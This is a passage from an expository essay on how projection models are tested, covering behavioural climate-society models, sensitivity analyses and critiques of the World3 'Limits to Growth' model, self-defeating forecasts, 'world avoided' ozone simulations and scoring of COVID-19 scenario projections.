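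The minority starts at 10%, and each extreme event adds 1.4 percentage points, about half of which fade within a year. Reaching the threshold therefore takes the equivalent of about 15 fresh events. About 40% of the 10,000 runs reached it, mostly too late to make much difference to temperatures in 2100. Wyse and colleagues picked settings that would make roughly half the runs tip, so the 40% is not evidence of how likely tipping is in the real world. If anything, the model overstates what a late change could achieve. In one run that tipped around 2090, annual emissions fell from about 100 billion tonnes of CO2 to below zero in a single step, which no real energy system could do.

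### Whether the baseline is a ceiling

The Climate Social Model and the model of Moore and colleagues give different answers about whether behaviour can push warming above the baseline, mainly because they allow people to do different things. The Climate Social Model includes norms from 0 to 1, so in many of its runs society leans towards higher emissions, and people can raise emissions above the baseline as well as cut them. Moore and colleagues calculate reductions from a world without climate policy. They allow a negative carbon price, which amounts to a subsidy for emissions, but their runs begin with 71% of people supporting climate policy, so policy nearly always tightens.

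Some of the other models settle the question in one formula. Wyse and colleagues calculate emissions as

E = r × (best-case emissions) + (1 − r) × (worst-case emissions)

where r is how often people speak up for action, as a share of all the opinions they voice. Since r is between 0 and 1, emissions can never exceed the worst case. Punnavajhala and colleagues multiply each region's worst-case emissions by the share of people who don't support action, with the same result. In Satheesh Kumar, Josić and colleagues (2025), in *From Opinion Polarization to Climate Action*, opinions run from −1 to 1 and emissions range from zero to a fixed maximum. In all of these models the worst case is a ceiling because the modellers wrote it that way, so their results are not evidence that it would be one in reality.

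Whether a baseline is a ceiling on emissions depends on what people and governments could do. If it assumes no climate policy and heavy use of coal, only something like large new subsidies for fossil fuels would push emissions above it, so it is reasonable to treat it as a ceiling, though emissions could still exceed it. A baseline that assumes today's policies is not a ceiling, because governments can repeal them.

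### Climate damage to the economy

Warming can also shrink the economy, which would probably lower emissions. Tebaldi, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Implications of climate change impacts for emission and land use scenario development* using GCAM, a model of the world's energy, farming, water and economy.

They ran GCAM without climate policy, then calculated the resulting climate and its effects on water supplies, hydropower, crop yields, farm workers' productivity in the heat, and the demand for heating and cooling. Then they ran GCAM again with these effects included. The original run gave 3.3 °C of warming by 2100, or 3.8 °C if the climate is unusually sensitive. Including the effects added less than 0.1 °C in both cases and raised annual CO2 emissions by at most a little over 1%.

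So the effect was small and in the opposite direction from what one would expect of a shrinking economy. Changes in heating and cooling contributed most. In the Amazon region, drier rivers produced less hydropower, and the replacement fuels raised emissions from energy and industry by about 10%. The impacts on people were much larger than the impact on temperature. Maize, rice and vegetables became up to 50–60% more expensive in some regions.

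The result depends on which kinds of damage the model includes. Tebaldi and colleagues left out storm damage to buildings and infrastructure, rising seas, wildfires and most effects on health, and the world economy in their model ended at most 1% smaller. Some economists infer much larger losses from historical data, although others dispute those estimates. Moore and colleagues used a central estimate of a 3.1% fall in emissions per degree of warming, with a range from a 10.2% fall to a 0.1% rise. Results from FRIDA, a newer model that links the climate and the economy in both directions, suggest that standard baselines may overestimate economic growth (Schoenberg 2025).

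It is therefore still uncertain whether this feedback raises or lowers emissions. On the central estimate, 3 °C of warming would lower emissions by about 9%. That effect is small compared with the policy response, which accounts for most of the 1.6 °C difference between Moore and colleagues' baseline and their most common cluster.

### Weather that hides the warming

People react to the weather they experience, which varies a lot from year to year. Moore and colleagues allow for the possibility that people judge what is normal by the previous eight years, and that opponents of climate policy give cold spells more weight than warm ones. A few cool years can then strengthen opposition even while the planet warms.

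Larson, Keys and colleagues (2026), in *Climate variability introduces uncertainty into future emissions pathways*, reran this model with many sequences of natural temperature swings. Emissions reached net zero about three years earlier than the median in the tenth of runs that were warmest between 2025 and 2034, and about three years later in the coldest tenth. Cold spells generally had somewhat more effect than equally large warm ones, because support was already rising and had less room to rise further.

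They also simulated an eruption in 2030 like Mount Tambora's in 1815, which cooled the world. Support for climate policy dropped sharply and took about five years to recover. Emissions stayed higher for decades and reached net zero nearly ten years later than in runs without eruptions. Smaller eruptions in 2023 and 2046, which were part of the same simulated weather, also contributed to the delay.

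Public opinion's reaction to warming is usually a balancing feedback, but over a decade or so the weather can reverse its effect. A substantial share of the runs that used the larger temperature swings of some land areas did not reach net zero by 2100.

### Forecasting or exploring

These models are based on little data. Moore and colleagues used seven years of changes in opinion and carbon prices to set up a model that runs for 80 years. When they predicted each year from the others, the typical error was $2.50 for the carbon price and 5.4 percentage points for opinion. This shows that the model can fill a gap in a short record, but not that it can project decades ahead. They could also learn more from the data about how opinion spreads than about how governments respond to it, even though government response is one of the main things the model is meant to explain. Moore (2022) says in *How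 to model society's response to climate change* that the ideal data, covering opinion, policy and behaviour over a long period around the world, do not exist.

Opinion in nine rich countries is also a poor substitute for world opinion. Punnavajhala and colleagues used a survey of 125 countries and estimated initial support at 76% in Asia, 60% in the rich countries and 54% in the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Larson and colleagues replaced the 71% in the original model with a range centred on 50%. The 71% comes from a question about whether climate change is a major threat, while the 125-country survey used a question about whether people would give up some of their income to fight it. In a model with thresholds, the choice of starting figure can determine whether policy gets going at all. Punnavajhala and colleagues also acknowledge that governments do not always do what most people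 want.

Each run also holds status quo bias and persuasiveness constant for 80 years. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that letting these change, for example because a country reforms its institutions, could produce more complex behaviour and more uncertainty. Epidemic models with a fixed responsiveness to deaths have the same weakness.

Moore and colleagues note that their modal path resembles independent estimates of what current policies and pledges would achieve, even though they did not use the pledges. In 2050 the path has emissions of 30 billion tonnes of CO2, within the estimated range of 23 to 40 billion. In 2030 it has 38 billion, slightly above the estimated range of 30 to 36 billion. But both the path and the estimates are projections, and neither has yet been tested against actual emissions in 2050. Agreement is even weaker evidence for the models of Punnavajhala and colleagues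 and Satheesh Kumar and colleagues, who adjusted their settings to reproduce an existing emissions scenario.

Larson and colleagues say their results are not predictions, and Wyse and colleagues call their model a "toy model", but Moore and colleagues describe a "high likelihood" that emissions cuts will accelerate. Their 48% is the share of runs in a cluster, and it would change if they drew the 11 unfitted quantities from different ranges. It also depends on when they did the work. Moore said in the Resources podcast episode *Fitting Behavior and Politics into Climate Models with Fran Moore* that the same exercise 10 or 15 years earlier would almost certainly have projected substantially more warming.

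The models are more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. Moore and colleagues found that the spread of opinion, the responsiveness of governments and the cost of clean technology explained much of the variation between their runs. A planner could run the model at several levels of status quo bias, including one high enough to keep policy from changing, and see how much of the projected warming depends on governments failing to respond.

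## Varying the numbers and the structure: sensitivity analysis of the World3 model

Moore and colleagues could not determine the values of half the quantities in their model of climate and society, so they ran it 100,000 times with different values. This is a form of sensitivity analysis, which means changing a model's inputs or structure to see how much the output changes. For fifty years, researchers have done the same kind of analysis on World3, a computer model of the world's people, industry and resources that is famous for projecting a global collapse. They still disagree about what the results show, mainly because most of the tests changed the model's numbers but not its structure.

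### The model and its standard run

World3 is the model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972). A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), led by Dennis Meadows, wrote the book for the Club of Rome, a loose network of people looking for new approaches to social and environmental problems. It sold about ten million copies.

The model covers the years 1900 to 2100 and treats the world as one unit. It has five sectors: population, industrial capital (factories and machines), agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two reinforcing loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more output, some of which is used to build more factories. The balancing loops come from limits. Farmland is finite, the stock of ores and fuels can only fall, and pollution shortens lives and reduces harvests. Many of these effects are delayed by years. Children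 take about 15 years to reach childbearing age, and some pollutants take up to 20 years to make people ill.

For their main run, the team assumed no great change in human values or in how the world economy had worked for the previous century. They called this run the "standard run", and later writers call it business as usual. Population, output and resources all change during the run, but the rules connecting them stay as they were before 1970.

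In the standard run, industry grows until it has used up much of its raw material. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, describes the rule that ends this growth. Industry devotes 5% of its capital to extracting resources until about half the stock is gone. The share then rises steeply, reaching 60% when a quarter of the stock is left. Too little capital remains to replace worn-out factories, so industrial output collapses, along with the fertiliser, energy and hospital supplies that depend on it. Population keeps rising for a while because so many people are young, then falls as the death rate climbs. The team called this pattern "overshoot and collapse".

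They then gave the model better technology from 1975 onwards, adding one improvement after another.

| Change to the standard run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None | Resources run short |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Also, recycling cuts the new resources needed per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
| Also, pollution per unit of output falls to a quarter | Food shortage |
| Also, farm yields double | Pollution |
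| Perfect birth control instead of higher yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
| All of these together | Eroded land, scarce resources and pollution at once, before 2100 |

The collapse went away only in runs where people also stopped growth on purpose, for example by limiting families to two children and building only enough factories to replace old ones.

### Changing three numbers by 10%

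The simplest sensitivity test changes one parameter by a small percentage, holds the others fixed and records how much the results change. Vermeulen and de Jongh did this for World3 in 1976. *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019) lists the parameters that mattered most, including the capital needed to produce a unit of output, the lifetime of that capital, the share of output that people consume, and the number of children they want.

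Vermeulen and de Jongh then changed three parameters at once and found that altering each by 10%, starting in 1975, was enough to avert the collapse of the world's population. One of their combinations raised the capital needed per unit of output and the share of output consumed, and shortened the lifetime of capital.

A simple example shows how such modest changes can have a large effect. Suppose a country has 100 units of capital, needs 3 units of capital to produce 1 unit of output a year, consumes 43% of its output and invests 35% in industry, and its capital lasts 14 years. Each year it builds 11.7 units of capital and loses 7.1, so its capital grows by about 4.5%. Now suppose three parameters each change by 10%, so that the country needs 3.3 units of capital per unit of output, consumes 47.3% of its output and invests only 30.7%, and its capital lasts 12.6 years. It now builds 9.3 units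 and loses 7.9, so growth drops to 1.4%. Growth falls by more than two-thirds because it is a small difference between two larger numbers.

Critics took this as proof that nobody should rely on the model. Austin and Cottler wrote in 1977 that the output of a model this sensitive is of "little practical interest". But the three changes in the example all slow industrial growth, which is what the MIT team recommended. The result fits the team's view that fast growth causes the collapse, though it weakens their claim that only a drastic change of course could prevent one.

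### Changing every number at once

Testing parameters one at a time, or in a few chosen combinations, leaves most combinations untried. Heath and colleagues tried a million combinations using Monte Carlo analysis. They gave each input a range of possible values with a probability for each, then picked every input's value at random for each run of the model from 1900 to 2100.

Heath and colleagues calculated the spread of each input from the original team's data where possible, and assigned one otherwise. For the assigned spreads, they used a standard deviation of 15% to 20% of the input's value if it rested on intuition or a single source, and 5% to 10% if it had several sources. They describe these percentages as essentially arbitrary.

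The outputs varied widely. The standard deviation of world population reached about 1.5 billion, or 0.43 of the 1970 population. In 2030 the middle half of the runs spanned 1.5 billion people and the middle 90% spanned 3.76 billion. Some runs passed 10 billion people, about 3 billion more than the peak in the standard run. The normalised standard deviation was 0.54 for industrial output per person and 3.6 for pollution, the least certain quantity.

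More than 95% of the runs followed nearly the same pattern of growth and decline. Of the 100 population curves that Heath and colleagues plotted, only two rose slowly all the way to 2100. They conclude that the exact numbers may be of little practical use but the pattern is still of interest.

This result is compatible with Vermeulen and de Jongh's finding that three small changes were enough to avoid collapse. They looked for a combination that averts the collapse, whereas Heath and colleagues measured how often such combinations turn up if every parameter varies independently. If each of the three parameters has a standard deviation of 10%, each has about a 16% chance of being at least 10% off in the helpful direction. All three are in only about 0.4% of runs, so a random search will nearly always miss that combination.

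Real economies might reach combinations of parameter values that independent sampling tends to miss, because the parameters can move together. Households that consume a larger share of output leave less for investment, and a government that wanted slower growth would change several parameters at once. The 95% is therefore the share of runs under one set of ranges, with the parameters assumed to be independent, and not the probability of a collapse.

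Heath and colleagues also kept every run, including some that strayed far from the known history of the 20th century, because they judged that there were too few of these to matter. Their results apply only if the parameters stay fixed for two centuries, as in the standard run.

### Refitting the model to fifty years of data

A modeller can also look for better numbers instead of asking what happens if the existing ones are wrong. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) did this with the version of World3 that the original team published in 2004. It compared the model with data on population, industrial output, food, pollution, resource use, services, human welfare and humanity's ecological footprint, mostly for the past 50 years.

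A computer program could adjust 35 parameters in World3. It varied each one in turn, kept the change that most reduced the total error, and repeated the process from there. The total error fell by 18%, although the fit to food, resources and welfare got worse.

The refitted model still collapsed, again because resources ran short. Population peaked a few years later and somewhat higher than in business as usual. Industrial output peaked higher but a little earlier, and pollution peaked about 50 years later. Nebel and colleagues put the onset of the collapse between 2024 and 2030, but warned against relying on the timing of the peaks.

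Some of the best-fitting values cannot be right. The program raised the share of working-age people who are in the workforce from 0.75 to 1.02, which would mean more workers than working-age people. It cut the time needed to convert farmland to towns and factories from ten years to about six months, and lengthened the delay before lasting pollution takes effect from 20 years to 116. Impossible values often compensate for a fault elsewhere, such as a wrong equation or a poor stand-in for the data. Nebel and colleagues used the concentration of carbon dioxide to stand for all pollution, and they suspect this explains the delayed pollution curve.

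Fifty years of mostly smooth data are also too little to determine 35 parameters. Nebel and colleagues found that different starting values led the search to different parameter values, though all of them produced a similar collapse. An earlier group that updated World3 also found that the collapse came later but still happened. According to Cambridge Network's *Innovations delay population collapse*, that group found that capital and farmland had become more productive than the 1972 team expected.

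### Finding which inputs the uncertainty comes from

A million runs show how uncertain the output is, and variance-based analysis shows which inputs are responsible. It gives each input a Sobol index, which is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if we knew that input's exact value.

Suppose a mine holds either 100 or 200 units of ore, and a factory uses either 2 or 4 units a year, with every combination equally likely. The ore lasts 25 years, 50 years (in two of the four cases) or 100 years. Finding out the size of the mine would remove, on average, 47% of the variance in how long the ore lasts, and so would finding out the rate of use. The remaining 5% or so comes from the interaction between the two, because the extra 100 units add 50 years if the factory uses ore slowly and only 25 if it uses it fast. A test that changes one input at a time from a single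 starting point cannot detect the interaction.

Interactions matter in World3 because several limits lie close together. Doubling resources does little good while pollution is out of control, and cutting pollution does little good once food runs short. In *Analysing the validity and robustness of the iconic World 3 global model*, Jochaud Du Plessix, Fenet and Longaretti (2021) describe a variance-based study of the whole model, a quick screening test, and an analysis of which feedback loops most influence its behaviour. They think some early analyses reached wrong conclusions because they treated input parameters too generally.

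In 2021, Edeling and colleagues did a similar analysis of CovidSim, the epidemic code behind Imperial College's Report 9, in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code*. They found that its results were most sensitive to 19 of its 940 parameters. The relative uncertainty in the output could be up to three times that in those inputs. A government with limited time for research would benefit from measuring those 19 first.

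Edeling and colleagues measured uncertainty about parameters, which they distinguished from uncertainty about the model's structure and about the scenario. Varying the length of the illness or the infectiousness of the virus would not have added people's own caution to Report 9's do-nothing run.

### What changing the numbers cannot find

Economists had raised the same objection to World3 from the start. In 1973 William Nordhaus published "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data", a critique of an earlier model by Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer whose methods the World3 team used. The chemist Ugo Bardi reads it as an attack on *The Limits to Growth* too.

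The same year, a group at the University of Sussex published *Models of Doom*, a book criticising *The Limits to Growth*. According to *Critical approaches to innovation and alternative policy models for innovation* (2025), the group complained of statistical imprecision and argued that enough social and technical progress could overcome natural limits or keep putting them off.

Nordhaus returned to the subject in *Lethal Model 2* (1992), after the World3 team published an updated book. He wrote in one heading that sensitivity analyses "do not matter". The team had doubled resources and doubled farm yields, but every run still lacked continuing technical progress and any way to replace scarce inputs with plentiful ones. With those assumptions, decline follows whatever the starting quantities are.

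A single improvement in resource supply or efficiency delays depletion, but only a continuing one can keep offsetting growth in use. In the standard run, the resources left in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use. If use grows by 4% a year, they last about 60 years, and doubling the stock adds only 16 more. Doubling the stock and cutting use per unit of output to a quarter, which together are equivalent to an eightfold increase in the stock, would make it last 110 years.

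If resource use per unit of output falls by 5% a year while output grows by 4%, total use shrinks by about 1% a year. All future use then adds up to only about 100 years' worth at the 1970 rate, so the stock never runs out. Varying the size of the stock could not have revealed this, because the model left out the fall in resource use per unit of output.

The critics' argument still requires that process to be strong. If resource use per unit of output fell by 1% a year, the historical pace for energy, the 250-year stock would last about 71 years, only 11 years longer than with no progress. The argument depends on how fast people economise on scarce materials and how readily they find more or switch to something else.

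Nordhaus made the point about the whole economy with a simple growth model. Labour accounts for 60% of production, capital for 20%, and land and natural resources for 10% each. The amount of land is fixed. If n is population growth, μ is the rate at which the use of resources declines, and h is the rate of technical progress, then

growth of output per person = (h − 0.2n − 0.1μ) ÷ 0.8

With population growing by 1% a year and resource use declining by 0.5%, technical progress must exceed 0.25% a year for people to get richer. Without any progress, output per person falls by 0.3% a year and people are about 27% poorer after a century. If progress is 1% a year, the low end of what Nordhaus gives for rich countries, they are about two and a half times as rich after a century.

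That reversal depends on two assumptions, as Nordhaus acknowledges. The first is that technology progresses at a constant rate. This is itself a business-as-usual assumption, since his formula doesn't make progress speed up when materials run short or slow down when research gets harder. The second is that labour and capital can always replace resources, though at a rising cost. If production needs some minimum amount of a resource that is running out, and technology doesn't reduce that minimum, decline is unavoidable. Nordhaus writes that a price system "can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it". He concludes that theory cannot settle the argument and that economists have to measure how strong these effects are.

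### Switching loops on and off

Tests of model structure are older than most of the tests described here. Tank-Nielsen (1976), in *Sensitivity Analysis in System Dynamics*, urged modellers to change a model's structure as well as its parameters. The feedback loop that critics most wanted added to World3 runs through prices. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, so manufacturers use less of it, recycle more and look for substitutes, while mining companies look for new deposits. These responses ease the shortage. World3 includes the cost of scarcity, as extra capital needed for extraction, but leaves out these responses.

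A modeller can build versions of the model with and without a doubtful feedback loop, then run each with randomly drawn parameters. Two doubtful loops give four versions. If nearly all the runs collapse in all four, the collapse doesn't depend on those loops. If the collapse disappears whenever prices respond to scarcity, research on how strongly they respond will be more useful than better estimates of everything else.

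Turner reports that in the MIT team's 1992 update, the model develops technology in pursuit of a goal, such as a tolerable level of pollution, instead of taking it as an outside input. The team had already tried this in its 1974 technical volume. Because this technology responds to problems, the critics' charge that the model lacks such feedback is less fair to the later versions, though the standard run still leaves it out.

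A model's structure also includes the form of its equations, not just which loops it contains. In American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), a columnist who rewrote World3 line by line counted about 150 equations and more than 400 constants and table entries. Many of the equations embody choices that a reader of the book would not notice. For example, the World3 team calculated life expectancy by multiplying together the effects of food, health services, pollution and crowding, and kept the result between 20 and 80 years. If they had added the effects instead, a complete loss of health services would have done much less harm. Both methods are reasonable, and varying the constants does not test one against the other.

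Heath and colleagues think a bigger choice, leaving a separate stock of renewable resources out of World3, nearly guarantees a collapse. It may also help explain why their million runs agreed so well, since by 2100 most of them had run down the same kind of non-refillable stock.

Models built by independent teams provide another check on structure. *The Limits to Growth* projected collapse, but a group in Bariloche, Argentina, found no comparable shortage of food or materials. *Understanding World Models* describes results ranging from mass starvation in the 21st century to prosperity for two or three times the population of the 1970s. That range is far wider than any produced by varying World3's parameters.

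### Modes of behaviour or dates

The MIT team responded to complaints about their numbers by saying that they were studying behaviour modes, meaning whether the system grows, oscillates or collapses. They left the vertical scales off their graphs to discourage readers from taking exact values. They wrote that the loops in a model determine its mode, and that different numbers would change when a collapse happened but not whether it happened. Without a model, they added, policymakers would rely on intuition, which rests on the same incomplete information and is harder to criticise because nobody writes it down.

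The million runs of Heath and colleagues largely support the view that a model's mode of behaviour depends on its feedback loops rather than its numbers. Vermeulen and de Jongh's 10% parameter changes count against it, and so does a small model that Nordhaus built, with diminishing returns to labour and a birth rate that rises with income. With one pair of coefficients, output per person in Nordhaus's model settled into a regular oscillation. With a slightly different pair, it fluctuated without any pattern. The loops were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the coefficients.

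Even if the team were right that World3's structure matters more than its numbers, that would be a reason to test the structure most. Their answer responds to doubts about the model's constants but doesn't address the objection that a feedback loop is missing.

The World3 team also went beyond describing modes of behaviour. They wrote in the Club of Rome's book that, if the present system did not change, "population and industrial growth will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". That date is a bound only if everything the model leaves out would end growth sooner. The wars and epidemics the team mentioned would, but prices and new technology could delay the end of growth, so it isn't one. The standard run doesn't give an earliest date either, because a war could end growth sooner.

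The columnist in American Scientist objected that the book is full of blunt statements about the future and that its makers offered it as a guide to policy. In the 1970s Forrester told a congressional committee that one way to slow population growth would be to slow investment in industry and food production. Advice with such serious consequences needs more support than a general tendency can provide.

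The World3 team wrote that the model is valid only up to the point where growth ends and collapse begins, because people would change their behaviour in a collapse and nobody knew how. Later users often overlook this limit, though Nebel and colleagues state it for their refitted version too. Most of Heath and colleagues' runs converge on about 3.5 billion people late in the century, which is past the point where the World3 team considered the model valid.

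### Agreement with data before the turning point

Turner compared three of the 1972 scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000. The standard run fitted best, with an average error below 20% for every quantity except the death rate. The other two, one with comprehensive technology and one with deliberate limits on growth, both projected more food and services than people had. Turner also pointed out that, contrary to a common belief, the book had not predicted a collapse by 2000, and that the world economy is still growing in that year in all its scenarios.

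Turner argued that the good fit provides some validation of World3, because a serious flaw in one part of the model would have spread to the others and shown up as a mismatch. This is true of the parts that were active, but the two mechanisms that end growth, resource depletion and pollution, were almost inactive. By Turner's estimates, between 76% and 91% of the world's resources were left in 2000, and in the model extraction doesn't start to take more capital until about half are gone. Pollution had reached two to three times its 1970 level, and the World3 team had assumed that even 40 times the 1970 level would shorten lives by only 10%.

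A version of World3 with neither mechanism would therefore have fitted those thirty years almost as well. Heath and colleagues similarly note that a plain exponential curve fitted to the data would match population and industrial output too. Some of the agreement was also luck, because birth and death rates both fell faster than in the standard run and the two errors nearly cancelled out in the population figure.

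Later comparisons found different scenarios closest to the data. In *Update to Limits to Growth*, Branderhorst (2020) compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of the model with data available in 2019, and published the results in 2021 under the name Gaya Herrington. All four came close to the data. The two closest were one with twice the resources, which ends in a steep collapse from pollution, and one with comprehensive technology, which ends in a moderate decline. Branderhorst could not choose between them, because on several measures the scenarios diverge only after 2020. Nebel and colleagues used different data for some sectors and found that business as usual fit slightly better than the scenario with twice the resources.

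Turner thought that full confirmation would require either a collapse or good evidence, gathered before one, about the thresholds and responses built into the model. Such evidence could come from the share of capital that goes into extracting fuels and ores, which has to climb steeply in the standard run before industry declines. If the lower of Turner's resource estimates is right and past trends continue, the climb should become noticeable in about 2030.

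## Judging a projection after people have acted on it

If governments change course before the decline that World3 projects, nobody will be able to tell from the outcome whether the standard run was right. Any projection that leads people to prevent what it projects has this problem, and the ozone layer is a well-studied example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to restrict CFCs and similar gases, and they later ended most production. The huge ozone losses that scientists had projected did not happen.

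### Why the outcome settles so little

A projection is self-defeating if people respond to it in ways that prevent the projected outcome. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* (2020) studies this with an SIR model in which a published forecast changes people's behaviour and therefore the epidemic.

If people have acted on a projection of disaster, the absence of the disaster is weak evidence against the projection. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a projection is right, and that if it is right, a response prevents the disaster nine times in ten. If people respond and no disaster occurs, the chance that the projection was right falls only to 47%. If nobody had responded, the absence of a disaster would have shown that the projection was wrong.

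Claiming that a disaster would have happened without action is not enough on its own, because people can say this about any failed projection. Before 2000, many computers stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that these machines would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments paid for repairs, and little went wrong. According to *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)*, a post on the personal blog Unintended Consequences, people still argue about whether the hundreds of billions of dollars were well spent.

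Some philosophers suggest that a projection can also succeed by changing events for the better. *Three ways in which pandemic models may perform a pandemic* makes this case for Report 9, which may have influenced scientific advice, policy and individual behaviour. LSE's *How models change the world and what we should do about it* (2021) would count such effects only after modellers have finished their work, partly because people disagree about which outcomes are desirable. *Performative Paternalism* makes a stronger objection, that scientists who deliberately use models to steer people impose their own values while appearing only to report the science. A false alarm can also change behaviour, so a projection's influence doesn't show that it was accurate.

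### Correcting for what people did

If a climate model projected too much warming because people emitted less than its makers assumed, rerunning it with the real emissions should give a temperature close to the observed one. Any remaining gap points to a fault in the model itself.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), applied this idea to 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They first compared each one with the warming that followed its publication, up to 2017 at the latest. Ten of the 17 agreed with observations within the range of uncertainty. Then, instead of literally rerunning the old models, they compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of forcing:

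implied warming for doubled CO2 = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from doubling atmospheric CO2. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations.

The best-known case is a projection that James Hansen of NASA and his colleagues published in 1988. Their middle scenario, which they thought perhaps the most plausible, gave about 54% more warming than occurred. But forcing in the scenario also grew 27% faster than it did in reality, mainly because of methane and halocarbons, which include CFCs. After adjusting for that difference (1.54 divided by 1.27), the model was about 21% too warm for a given amount of forcing, which is within the uncertainty. The Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs, probably caused part of the original error.

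The correction can also lower a projection's score. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to extra forcing at once, with no delay while the oceans take up heat, so they projected too much warming for a given amount of forcing. They also left out every greenhouse gas except CO2, which made their forcing too low and offset the first error. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no warming, one 1970 projection scored 0.91 for temperature but only 0.41 for warming per unit of forcing. RealClimate (2019), a website run by climate scientists, took the study as a reason for more confidence that current models are right for mostly the right reasons. The corrected comparison supports that conclusion better than a match on temperature alone, which can come from two offsetting errors.

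Warming per unit of forcing is a poor measure of a model's accuracy when forcing changes abruptly, because the oceans respond slowly. Hansen's model matched observations on this measure under his two higher scenarios but not under the lowest, where forcing stops rising after 2000, even though the physics was the same in all three.

A larger limitation is that this check does not test the emissions assumptions. Most of the old projections overestimated future CO2, and the correction removes that error from the score. This is fair to physicists, who can't be expected to predict coal sales, but the emissions are often what people dispute in a business-as-usual projection, as with RCP8.5. The inputs must also be measured independently of the outcome. If a modeller estimates how often people met from the number of deaths, then puts that contact rate into an epidemic model, the model will reproduce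 the deaths almost regardless of its faults.

### Simulating the world avoided

The opposite approach is to keep the old assumptions and use a better model to calculate what would have happened. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, did this with a model that links atmospheric chemistry, temperature and winds. They assumed that production of ozone-depleting gases grew by 3% a year from 1974. In the model, the world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. At midday in a northern summer, fair skin would burn in about 5 minutes instead of 15.

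The simulation also included a reinforcing feedback that extrapolating a trend would leave out. As the lower stratosphere over the tropics cooled, chlorine there began to destroy ozone much faster, through the same reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. Ozone absorbs sunlight, so losing it cooled the air further. Tropical ozone at that height fell to almost nothing between 2052 and 2058.

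Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, added the effect of UV radiation on plants. They estimated that without the treaty, plants and soils would hold 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of the century. That would leave an extra 115 to 235 parts per million of CO2 in the air and add 0.5 to 1.0 °C of warming. The ranges reflect different assumptions about how much UV radiation stunts plants. Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, reports that the greenhouse effect of the ozone-depleting gases themselves would add another 1.7 °C, for a total of about 2.5 °C.

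These studies back up the claim that a disaster would have happened by giving a mechanism and numbers that other researchers can check. Garcia, Kinnison and Marsh (2012), in *"World avoided" simulations with the Whole Atmosphere Community Climate Model*, got a similar global ozone collapse from an independent model. When they switched off the fast chlorine reactions in the tropics, the collapse was delayed by 5 to 10 years but still happened, so it doesn't depend on the feedback loop that makes it so sudden.

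Scientists cannot observe the avoided world, so the closest they can come to testing these projections is to test the run with the treaty. *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* reports that UV levels at clean-air sites have stayed roughly constant for about 20 years, whereas without the treaty they would have risen by about 20% at middle latitudes. The measurements show that the treaty run is realistic at today's chlorine levels. But in the simulation by Newman and colleagues, chlorine (with bromine converted to its chlorine equivalent) reaches about seven times its real peak by 2050, where scientists have no observations to check the model against. Any errors in the model carry over into the avoided world. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* warns that estimates of the warming the treaty prevented are very uncertain,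 because models do a poor job of reproducing the cooling that ozone loss causes.

The growth rate is also a choice. A rate of 3% looks cautious compared with the 12% to 17% a year at which CFC production had been growing before 1974, and an earlier study used 5% to 7%. The old trend could not have lasted, however, because growth of 12% a year until 2065 would have multiplied production about 30,000 times. The official assessment published by the United Nations calls uncontrolled growth of 3% to 3.5% an "extreme scenario".

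The weakest assumption is that nobody responds. Newman and colleagues assumed that Molina and Rowland's warning never came, so their run measures the combined value of the discovery and the treaty. According to Eos, people in the study by Young and colleagues still haven't noticed what CFCs do when the damage becomes obvious in the 2040s. Garcia and colleagues concede that a global ozone collapse would probably bring a quick response, and they simulated one by stopping emissions in 2057. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics recovered within about five years, while the polar losses and most of the extra warming lasted until the simulation ended in 2070. A late ban would therefore have prevented much of the 67% loss. As with lockdowns, comparing a policy with a world that never reacts exaggerates what the policy achieved.

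### Scoring only the scenarios that came close

Modellers who publish several scenarios can later score those whose assumptions turned out to be nearly right. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, did this for a project where several teams model the same scenarios and the organisers combine the results. Between February 2021 and November 2022 the project published 14 rounds of four scenarios. Most rounds combined two uncertain assumptions at two levels each, such as high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less contagious variant.

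Howerton and colleagues discarded every week after a variant the scenarios had not anticipated made up more than half of US infections. This happened 22 weeks into a round on average. For the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenarios closest to the real vaccination figures and properties of the virus. This left 31% of the original material.

In those weeks, the hub's 95% ranges contained the real number of cases 79% of the time, compared with about 40% for a typical single team. The combined projections had much smaller errors than simply assuming nothing would change, but did worse than forecasts made four weeks ahead, which could use newer data. They correctly identified only 24% of the periods when cases, hospital admissions or deaths were rising.

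This method separates bad assumptions from bad modelling without simulating an imaginary world. But with four scenarios to choose from, one may come close to reality by luck. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the closest scenario afterwards gives the scenarios an advantage over ordinary forecasts, which get only one attempt. If the models were sound, the weeks with the most realistic assumptions should also have had the most accurate projections. That was true in only 57% of their comparisons, so the hub's projections were sometimes more accurate when their assumptions were less realistic.

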